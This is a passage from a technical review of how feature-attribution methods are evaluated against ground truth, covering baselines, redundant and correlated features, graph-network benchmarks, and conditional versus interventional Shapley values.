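Even a linear model needs a baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, write the attribution of feature $i$ in such a model as

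$$w_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\hat{x}_i$ the baseline value. For the flat of 80 square metres, 2 kilometres out and 40 years old, the average flat as baseline gave 240, 90 and 0 euros. A baseline of all zeros gives 960, −60 and −80 euros. Age now has a larger score than distance in absolute size, although neither the model nor the flat has changed. The comparison is with a brand-new flat in the city centre that has no floor area.

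Mamalakis and colleagues show what this means for a trained network. They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. The network receives a map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation, with 10,512 grid points, and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this well it has to separate the warming or cooling caused by outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, from natural fluctuations. Its mean error on test data was 0.068°C. For the 2022 map from one simulation, it predicted 15.4°C, and Mamalakis and colleagues attributed this one prediction using four baselines:

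| Baseline map | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the strongest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

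The Himalayas are among the most important regions in explaining why the prediction for 2022 is warmer than for the late nineteenth century, but they are not prominent in the comparison with zero. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP produced almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice of method. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this close agreement to the network's simple architecture and the nearly linear task, so the agreement may not carry over to more complex models.

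The attributions differed from a simple map of the temperature differences. The Arctic warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but received little attribution. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, but the comparison with 2025 did not highlight it. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network had learned to ignore El Niño as a natural fluctuation. The comparison with an all-zero map would not have provided this information about what the network relies on.

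Some methods, including the common practice of multiplying each input value by its gradient, have a built-in baseline of zero. They give a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, even if another value would have changed the model's output a lot. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that scores computed with different baselines address different questions, so comparing them can wrongly suggest that the methods disagree. In a benchmark, the comparison could also wrongly suggest that one method is better than another.

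Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because zero is the background. For DNA sequences, they use the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may want an explanation based only on what they can change. The baseline would then have the applicant's own age, so age would score zero no matter how much the model used it. That score would mislead an auditor checking the model for age discrimination.

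### One prediction or the whole model

The loan applicant asks about one decision and the auditor about the model's general behaviour. A global score does not simply summarise the local ones. In the rent model, age has a non-zero local attribution for every building that is not exactly of average age, but the signed attributions average to zero. Their average absolute value is above zero, and the loss ratio is 1. All three figures are correct global descriptions of the same model.

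The max model shows the opposite pattern. Suppose that the two warning signs are both present in half of all cases and both absent in the other half, and that the correct output is 1 when they are present and 0 otherwise. The model then makes no errors. Scrambling $x_1$ has no effect where both signs are present, because $x_2$ alone keeps the output at 1. Where both are absent, scrambling introduces a false sign half the time and triggers a false alarm, so the overall error rate rises from 0 to 25%. Someone who removed $x_1$ only from inputs where the model raises an alarm would find no reliance on it. Fisher and colleagues' ratio is undefined here because the original loss is zero, so a benchmark with noise-free labels and a perfect model would need to use the difference in loss instead.

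*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows how to state such questions exactly. It describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the effects. The behaviour can be a single prediction, the loss on one prediction or the loss on a whole dataset, so this choice also determines whether the score is local or global.

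Anyone building a benchmark that takes its ground truth from the model must still choose which question about the model an attribution should answer before scoring any method. They no longer have to choose between the rule's inputs, the associated features and the causes of the label. Without a chosen question, the benchmark can test little beyond the Dummy axiom. For example, if the correct scores for the max model are set at ½ and ½, a method designed to report the effect of removing one feature will fail for returning 0 and 0, even though it reported that effect correctly.

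## Redundant and correlated features: one dataset, many accurate models

Two identical columns are enough to make the data-generating and model-reliance ground truths differ. Suppose that the label is $y = x_1$ and that $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every row, perhaps because someone saved the same temperature readings twice under different names. Every linear model

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 \quad \text{with } w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

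predicts all the labels exactly, so the data allow infinitely many perfect models.

Someone who computed a benchmark's labels from $x_1$ would put only $x_1$ in the ground-truth mask. The table below scores a faithful attribution for each of four perfect models, using the input $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ and a baseline of zero. The score is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on $x_1$.

| Weights $w_1$, $w_2$ | Faithful attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Score of the faithful attribution | Score of a method that always names $x_1$ |
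|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, −2 | 6, −4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The model with weights 0 and 1 uses only $x_2$, so a faithful attribution assigns $x_1$ zero and gets the worst possible score. A method that always selects $x_1$ gets a perfect score without using the model.

If the mask included both columns because both are associated with the label, every score in the table would rise to 1. The benchmark would then stop penalising the faithful attributions, but it also could not detect the method that ignores the model.

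Test data cannot distinguish the four models, because they all have zero error. Their outputs differ only when $x_1 \neq x_2$. For example, the outputs are 2, 1, 0 and 6 when $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$. This input is outside the data support, the set of inputs that can occur under the data distribution. Conditional attribution, which fills in an unknown copy from the known one, gives all four models the same scores.

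### How training divides the weight

The labels do not determine which perfect model a training procedure produces. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. For a given sum of the weights, this penalty is smallest when they are equal, so ridge always splits the weight evenly between duplicates. For example, weights of ½ and ½ give a penalty of $0.5\lambda$, whereas weights of 1 and 0 give $\lambda$. If the features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, each weight is 0.476.

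The lasso penalty $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$ is the same for every split of a given total into non-negative weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights must add up to 0.95, but every such split fits equally well. Coordinate descent, a common algorithm for the lasso, adjusts one weight at a time. If it starts from zero, it sets the first column's weight to 0.95 and the second's to 0, so swapping the columns in the file would swap the attributions.

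Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Identical columns have identical slopes, so both weights change by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training without a penalty ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and a different random start leads to a different split.

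### When the copy is imperfect

Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, and the label is still exactly $x_1$. Only the weights 1 and 0 now fit the label perfectly, but some other weights come very close. A model with weights of ½ and ½ has an $R^2$ of 0.995, and a model that returns $x_2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.98. In this two-feature example, a model could therefore put half its weight on the wrong feature and still fit as closely as the network of Mamalakis and colleagues did.

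Label noise makes the split harder to learn. The table below shows the standard deviation of the error in weights estimated by ordinary least squares when the noise has the same variance as $x_1$.

| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Rows of data | Typical error in $w_1$ | Typical error in $w_1 + w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

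With 100 rows and a correlation of 0.99, a fitted model could easily have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, although the labels depend only on $x_1$. The data determine the sum of the weights well but the split between them only poorly. A hundred times as many rows would reduce the error in the split tenfold, but more data would not help if the features were exact duplicates.

Even without noise, gradient descent has trouble recovering the individual weights of two highly correlated features. At a correlation of 0.99, it corrects the sum of the weights 199 times as fast as the difference between them. If training stops once the predictions are good, much of the initial random difference remains.

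### Ten networks for each dataset

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested whether neural networks behave like this. They used the additive benchmark that Mamalakis and colleagues had built from maps of sea surface temperature, this time with 460 ocean cells per map. They strengthened the correlations between cells in nine steps, each time mixing the previous correlation matrix with a matrix of ones:

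$$\Sigma_i = (1 - w_i)\,\Sigma_{i-1} + w_i\,\Sigma_{\text{ones}}$$

The mixing weight $w_i$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. By this formula, two cells with no correlation in the real data have a correlation of 0.10 after the first step, 0.85 after the fifth and 0.94 after the sixth.

For each of the nine settings, Krell and colleagues generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps. They trained ten networks on each set, differing only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks. They computed attributions for 100 validation maps with several methods. The main ones were Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input value by the slope of the output, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling. For each map, they correlated every network's attribution with the known attribution from the labelling function and with the other networks' attributions.

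With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement with the known attribution did not fall as the correlations grew. It rose at first, probably because strongly correlated maps are simpler and the networks predicted better. But the spread became much wider, increasing sharply at the sixth setting, so that some attributions matched the known one closely and others poorly. With a million training maps, the agreement was nearly perfect at every level of correlation. The least-squares table would suggest this pattern, since a strong correlation leaves the split uncertain until there are enough data to settle it.

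The wider spread could come from the networks or from the attribution methods. Krell and colleagues checked the methods with two faithfulness measures, which replace the values in some input cells and test whether the output changes more when those cells have larger attributions. Stronger correlations did not noticeably lower the faithfulness scores, so Krell and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned different functions.

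Input × Gradient supports this conclusion more directly, because its scores depend only on the network and the input. If two networks get different scores for the same map, their slopes at that map must differ, so they are different functions even if their predictions are almost equal. The slopes describe what happens when one cell changes and its neighbours do not, which is rare in strongly correlated data. The networks may therefore differ mainly in how they would respond to maps that rarely occur.

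The networks' agreement with one another rose roughly in line with their agreement with the known attribution. Krell and colleagues suggest that a scientist without a known attribution could retrain a network several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less informative, because ridge regression returns the same weights every time it is fitted to duplicate columns, but a faithful attribution of the fitted model gives half the credit to a column that the labelling rule never used.

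When Krell and colleagues grouped the cells into two-by-two blocks, the SHAP scores agreed substantially more with the known attribution. This makes sense if the networks divided the weight differently among neighbouring cells but gave each neighbourhood about the same total, as with the well-determined sum $w_1 + w_2$. The block scores are useful to a climate scientist looking for an influential region, but would be less useful to an auditor who needs to know which of two correlated features a lender's model uses.

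### Graph benchmarks that a model can solve by counting edges

The design of a network, like its random starting weights, can favour one solution over another. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found this in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, using benchmarks made of graphs. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of the node's neighbours. Benchmark designers usually attach a small pattern called a motif to a larger random graph, and the motif's nodes form the mask.

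Fontanesi and colleagues used four datasets, each with two classes of graphs. They also calculated the average degree of every graph, where a node's degree is its number of edges:

| Dataset | Motifs in class 0 | Motifs in class 1 | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | none | 3 × 3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA2Motif | five-node cycle | house | 2.00 | 2.08 |
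| GridHouse | grid or house | grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | at least one blue house | at least one green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

In the first three datasets the ranges do not overlap, so a model can classify every graph correctly from its average degree without recognising any motif. This happens in BA2Motif because the house (a square with a triangle on top) is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, which raises the average degree of a 25-node graph by 2/25, or 0.08.

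Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of network. GIN and GC are convolutional, meaning that they learn separate weights for each round of updates. GESN is recursive and repeats the same kind of update with untrained random weights. The best model of each kind had an accuracy of 1 on the training, validation and test data of all four datasets.

They then scored attributions against two masks. The official mask contains the nodes of the motif, while the alternative mask contains all nodes with a degree above 3, since these raise the average degree. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen node inside the mask has a higher attribution than one outside it, so chance is 0.5. On BA2Motif, Integrated Gradients scored 0.776 against the official mask and 1.0 against the degree mask when applied to GESN. It scored 1.0 against the official mask and 0.412 against the degree mask when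 applied to GIN. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN used average degree to solve the three datasets and that the convolutional networks used the motifs.

If they are right, the official benchmark would penalise Integrated Gradients for explaining GESN accurately. But the evidence for what GESN learned comes from the same attribution methods such a benchmark is supposed to test.

### Attributions as evidence of the learned rule

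Fontanesi and colleagues also applied CAM, a method that splits a network's final score into one contribution per node. Its results often contradict those of Integrated Gradients (IG):

| Dataset | Network | IG, official mask | IG, degree mask | CAM, official mask | CAM, degree mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
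| BA2grid | GC | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA2Motif | GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.823 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

For the convolutional networks, Integrated Gradients fits the degree mask better in five of the six cases, and CAM fits the official mask better in five of the six. On BA2Motif, GC scores well on both masks and slightly better on the degree mask with either method, although Fontanesi and colleagues group it with the networks that use the motifs.

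They attribute the high degree-mask scores of Integrated Gradients to its use of gradients. The nodes in these three datasets carry no information of their own, so the nodes with the most connections influence the output most. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence that Integrated Gradients provides about GESN.

Ranking the nodes by degree, without any model, can produce nearly the same scores. For example, in a BA2Motif graph with a house, the 20 nodes outside the house might include 13 with one edge, three with two, two with three, one with six and one with eight. The five house nodes have degrees of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. Ranking all 25 nodes by degree would then score 0.80 against the official mask, because most nodes outside the house have only one edge, and 1.0 against the degree mask. GESN's attributions scored 0.776 and 1.0. They may resemble a degree ranking because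 GESN classifies by average degree, or because well-connected nodes get larger internal values in such a network regardless of what it computes from those values.

The degree mask is also doubtful as ground truth for the degree rule. The classes differ by a single edge inside the house, while well-connected nodes occur in the random part of both. If one edge joins the house to the rest of the graph, at least one end of the extra edge has a degree of only 3 and falls outside the mask. The well-connected nodes contribute most to the average degree when the baseline is an empty graph, but the extra edge accounts for the whole difference when the baseline is a graph of the other class. The correct attribution therefore depends on the baseline, as it does for the temperature maps of Mamalakis and colleagues.

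The HouseColors results give Fontanesi and colleagues some support. The average degree is useless in this dataset, and with both methods the attributions for all three networks score at least 0.947 against the official mask, so GESN can learn a motif and the methods can locate it. However, the nodes in HouseColors also have colours, so it differs from the other datasets in more than the usefulness of the degree.

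Changing the graphs would test the networks without relying on any attribution method. On BA2Motif, it would take only one edge to make the two rules disagree:

| Graph | House present | Average degree | Answer by the house rule | Answer by the degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle graph | no | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| House graph | yes | 2.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle graph with one edge added to the random part | no | 2.08 | 0 | 1 |
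| House graph with one edge deleted from the random part | yes | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |

A network that relies on average degree should change its answer on both altered graphs, and a network that recognises houses should change it on neither. The experimenter should also move an edge within the random part, which leaves the average degree unchanged. If that alters the answer too, the network may be responding to the unusual shape of the graph. All the altered graphs must lie outside the original data, because the two rules agree on every graph in the dataset.

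### Five pitfalls of planted motifs

BA2Motif is one example of a wider problem that Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) described in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the five pitfalls they identified in graph benchmarks.

The first is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its output regardless of the input. A classifier can output "cycle" by default and switch to "house" only when it detects a house. Nothing in a cycle graph then produces the "cycle" output, so a mask on the cycle is wrong for that network. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows that this can happen, using a graph network that can be converted into decision trees with human-readable rules. On a dataset of houses and cycles, the network learned only what a house is and classified cycles as "not houses".

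Redundant evidence is a problem when part of a motif is enough for the correct answer, because a faithful attribution need not cover the rest. Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, that part of a motif can suffice. *DT+GNN* gives an example in which the network's rule can be read. On the Tree-Cycle dataset, the network has to tell nodes on a cycle from nodes in a tree, and it does so by checking whether a node's neighbours have a degree of 2. The correct explanation for a node is then the neighbours of its neighbours, which give the neighbours that degree, and the remaining nodes of the cycle play no part.

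A trivial explanation is a simple rule, such as naming the nearest nodes, that matches the mask without using the neural network. *GraphFramEx* (Amara et al., 2022) found that personalised PageRank did best on synthetic benchmarks. Personalised PageRank scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps returning to the node of interest. It depends only on the graph, so it succeeds without describing the neural network, just as the method that always names $x_1$ does.

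The last two pitfalls are a weak network and an architecture poorly suited to the task. A network that makes many errors may not have learned the motif, and some architectures make the prediction depend on information from the rest of the graph. In both cases, attributions can differ from the mask without being wrong.

Faber and colleagues still used planted answers, and they objected even more strongly to testing an explanation by removing parts of the graph. If either of two motifs is enough for a class and a graph contains both, removing one leaves the output unchanged, as in the model that returned the larger of two features. The altered graph may also be unlike the training data. Faber and colleagues built three new synthetic datasets to avoid the pitfalls, and none of the attribution methods they tested did well on all three.

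### Accepting several masks

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, accept that a mask is the wrong standard when the network relies on something else. Their software library, GraphXAI, allows a graph to have several valid masks and scores an attribution against the one it matches best:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max_{M \in \zeta} \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

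Here $\zeta$ is the set of valid masks and $P$ is the set of features the attribution marks as important. The fraction is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the number in at least one of them. In a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, for example, carbon rings with either of two chemical groups count as valid explanations.

For the duplicate columns, the valid masks would be $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$. A faithful attribution of the model that uses only $x_2$ now gets a full score, but so does the method that always names $x_1$, even though it is wrong about that model. If the model uses both columns equally, a faithful attribution highlights both and scores only ½. The best-match rule also requires a complete list of the ways to solve the task. For BA2Motif, a designer who overlooked average degree would have left out a solution.

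Agarwal and colleagues also provide ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs that they say avoids redundant explanations, weak networks and trivially correct answers. Even when a labelling rule has a unique explanation, a network may not follow that rule. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this for networks that predict poorly, but the networks of Fontanesi and colleagues all had perfect accuracy.

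GraphXAI reports a separate faithfulness score, which is more useful here. It measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when only the features ranked highest by the attribution are kept (the top quarter in the published tests). A method that matches the mask but misdescribes the network can do well on accuracy and badly on faithfulness. When methods explained which node properties mattered, even the most faithful one was only 0.001 better than random scores, a weakness that a mask might have hidden.

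### Changing the network on purpose

A benchmark can also test whether an attribution changes when the network does. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) does this with MixMotif, a dataset with an adjustable link between each motif and a particular type of surrounding graph. The paper trains one network on data without this link and another on data with the link set to 0.7. The second network can use the surrounding graph as a clue to the class.

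The test applied PGExplainer, a method that learns to select important edges, to both networks. Its explanations for the two were similar and still mostly followed the motifs. If the second network did rely on the surrounding graph, PGExplainer missed this, and a score based on the motif mask would have rewarded the mistake.

This comparison follows the principle that Rawal and colleagues call model relativism, because it requires different explanations for different models. The experimenter needs evidence that the biased network learned the bias in the data, but doesn't need a complete mask for that network. Swapping the surrounding graphs while keeping the motifs could provide this evidence.

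### Graph benchmarks without a planted answer

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) abandons planted answers and argues that explanations must reflect "the model's behavior, not the oracle", where the oracle is the known labelling rule. The study compared eight attribution methods on ten graph tasks and generated about two million explanations.

To compute their faithfulness measure, pertinence, for edges, the benchmark removes edges one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, until the prediction changes or 100 edges are removed. It then removes the same number of edges in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the network's output is lower under the attribution's order than under the random order, averaged over many random orders.

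A similar test would work for the two duplicate columns. If a model uses only $x_2$, removing $x_2$ changes its output and removing $x_1$ does not, so the method that always names $x_1$ would correctly fail. But redundancy causes a different problem when the model itself can use either of two features.

Suppose a graph has ten edges and the network's output is 1 if edge A or edge B is present, and 0 otherwise. The best possible ranking puts A and B first. After the first removal the output is still 1, just as it is after one random removal, so this step adds nothing to the score. After the second removal the output is 0, whereas in 44 of 45 cases it is still 1 after two random removals. The pertinence is the average of the two steps, 0.49. If the output depended on A alone, a ranking with A first would score 0.9.

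A random ranking would average only 0.09 in the example with two sufficient edges, so pertinence can still separate good methods from bad ones on the same network. Scores from different networks are harder to compare, because an equally good ranking gets a lower score when the evidence is redundant. Nerini and colleagues found very low pertinence for several widely used methods, and redundancy may explain part of that result. Redundancy would also make a fixed threshold for acceptable pertinence too strict for some networks.

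Removing edges brings back the problem of off-support inputs. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) compares the measures used in recent papers on graph explanations and separately marks those applied without allowing for this problem. In BA2Motif, the result of the test can depend heavily on which edge it removes. Deleting the house's extra edge leaves a five-node cycle, which is the other class's motif in the training data. Deleting any other edge leaves a shape that is neither class's planted motif, and the labels do not determine how a network with perfect accuracy should classify it.

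## Conditional and interventional importance

Deleting an edge from a graph or changing one of two duplicate columns can produce an input that never occurs in the data. Attribution methods can also produce such inputs when they fill in values for unknown features. They can draw these values from the whole dataset or only from cases that resemble the input. When features are correlated, this choice affects which of the two ground truths the scores match.

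### Two value functions

The two options correspond to two definitions of the Shapley value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Conditional attribution defines it as

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

and interventional attribution defines it as

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $X$ is a random row of data, $x$ is the input to be explained, and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. The symbol $do$ comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and stands for setting a value instead of observing it.

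Suppose we know only that a flat has a floor area of 80 square metres. The conditional value is the average prediction for the flats in the data with that area. If large flats tend to be far from the city centre, their greater distances lower this average. The interventional value is the average prediction after setting the area of every flat in the data to 80 square metres and leaving its distance and age unchanged. This average therefore uses the distances of all flats in the data.

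Some papers call the conditional version "on-manifold", and the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold". The two versions agree when the features are independent.

### Two features with a correlation of 0.8

Take the model $f(x) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both features are standard normal, with correlation 0.8. The input is $x = (1, 1)$.

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
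|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The values differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Observing $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8, but setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ at its average of 0. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.4$$

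The interventional values are 1 and 0, so only they give the unused feature the zero that the Dummy axiom requires.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional score for any linear model with two such features. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\phi_1 = w_1 x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(w_2 x_1 - w_1 x_2)$$

and the formula for $\phi_2$ is the same with the subscripts exchanged.

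How a benchmark scores the two attributions depends on its mask. The table shows the share of the total attribution that falls inside each possible mask.

| Ground-truth mask | Interventional (1, 0) | Conditional (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.4 |

The second mask would apply if the labels had been computed from $x_2$ and the model had learned to return $x_1$, which would still explain 64% of the variance in the labels. Conditional attribution would then score higher, even though it gives most of the credit to $x_1$, the wrong feature by the benchmark's standard, and some to $x_2$, which the model ignores. Over many models of this kind, interventional attribution would have the higher average score only if more than half of the models used the planted feature, so the comparison would partly measure what the models had learned. A score that considers only the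 top-ranked feature would not separate the methods, since both rank $x_1$ first.

### Models that agree on the data

Conditional attribution has a further limitation, which follows directly from its definition. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models with the same output for every input in the data support. A random row $X$ that satisfies $X_S = x_S$ still lies in the support, so $f(X) = g(X)$, and therefore

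$$E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = E[g(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \quad \text{for every } S$$

The Shapley formula uses the model only through these averages, so $f$ and $g$ receive identical conditional attributions, however differently they behave elsewhere.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example with duplicate features that makes the consequence easy to see. Two binary features are always equal, and are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. For the input (1, 1), the scores for a model that returns $x_1$ and one that returns $x_2$ are:

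| Model | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x_1$ | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| $g(x) = x_2$ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ |

The two models differ only on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Finding out which copy a model uses therefore requires information about how it behaves outside the support of the data. Gradients also provide such information, as they did for the networks of Krell and colleagues.

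The proof does not apply to the example with a correlation of 0.8, because every pair of values can occur under a normal distribution. Conditional attribution distinguishes the models there, but only weakly. It gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the model that returns $x_1$, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the model that returns $x_2$. The score of $x_1$ differs between the models by $1 - \rho$, which is 0.2 here and 0.01 at a correlation of 0.99. Someone estimating the conditional averages from data could easily miss a difference that small. The difference is 1 at any correlation under interventional attribution.

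In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues consider it an advantage that models with the same behaviour on the data get the same explanation. They also show what conditional attribution measures when a model is as good as possible. If the model's output equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

which is a property of the data alone. A feature then gets credit for the information it adds about the label.

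To test this, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on survey data about drug consumption. The forest predicted from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had ever taken LSD, with an accuracy of 82.2%. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These figures agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data.

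For a very good model, conditional attribution approximates a data-generating ground truth, but it does not exactly recover the inputs of the labelling rule. It also credits a redundant copy of an input, and a feature that is informative only in combination with others, such as one bit of an XOR or a suppressor variable.

### The input and the quantity it records

The dispute over the two value functions began with SHAP, a method and software package for Shapley values that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Their theory used conditional averages, which are hard to compute, and their software approximated them with interventional ones. Aas and colleagues developed better estimates of the conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues replied that the interventional averages were the right quantity to compute, so the approximation didn't need improving.

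Their argument distinguishes a quantity in the world from the number that someone enters into a model. The floor area of a flat and the area field on a form usually agree, but anyone can type a different number into the field and observe the new prediction. Typing in 80 does not move the flat away from the city centre, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. The calculation requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the model's output, so it does not matter whether area affects distance in the real housing market, distance affects area, or something else affects both.

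This is a good argument for describing what the model uses with interventional attribution, but some people who ask for an attribution may want to know something else.

### Impossible inputs

Critics object that interventional attribution runs the model on inputs that make no sense. In census data, according to *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), it can combine "never married" with "husband". Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. For images, the method often replaces pixels with black ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to predict "dog" when a picture contains many random black pixels. The attribution for a real photograph of a dog could then largely reflect that tendency.

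Janzing and colleagues treat these inputs as hypothetical settings of a function, which need not describe a possible person or picture. Rozenfeld regards the difficulty as a practical one, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and expects that users can often reduce it. Off-support behaviour can also start to matter after deployment. If two duplicate columns come from the same thermometer and one data feed fails, only a model that uses the failed column will make errors. Conditional attribution computed on data from before the failure could not have distinguished that model from one that uses the other column.

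Nevertheless, a developer can exploit a model's off-support behaviour to change an interventional attribution while changing very few predictions on real data. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further, penalising any change in output when the entry for sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data and had the same test accuracy. Its average interventional score for sex was zero, while its conditional attributions remained similar to the original network's.

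Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional attribution can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. But the interventional score of zero is accurate for the recorded sex, because the penalty had made the network ignore that field. The network could still infer sex from other entries, such as "husband". An auditor needs the interventional score to find out whether the network uses the recorded sex, but could learn more from the conditional score about whether its predictions still vary with sex. A high conditional score would not prove that the network had found a substitute for sex, because any useful feature that happens to correlate with sex would also produce one.

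### An outlier test with a planted answer

Frye and colleagues also ran a benchmark with a known answer. Each row of their synthetic data has 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In normal rows, all the features are close to the hidden value. In the outliers, which make up 1% of the rows, the first five features are close to the opposite value. They trained an isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, at each of several noise levels. Every forest classified the data with 100% accuracy.

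An attribution for an outlier counted as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. Interventional attribution failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional attribution had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

The failures arose because interventional attribution mixes values from different rows. If half of a row's features are near 0 and the other half come from a row where they are near 1, the result looks like an outlier even though both original rows were normal. The forests often classified such mixtures as outliers, which is correct in the sense that a mixed row breaks the correlations in the data. The dispute is over whether a model's response to an artificial outlier belongs in the explanation of a real one.

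The mask in this test also comes from the rule that generated the outliers. Perfect accuracy does not establish that a forest uses the first five features more than the rest, especially since a row is an outlier only because those five are inconsistent with the other fifteen. The test therefore shows that conditional attribution better recovers how the outliers were made, but not which attribution better describes the forest.

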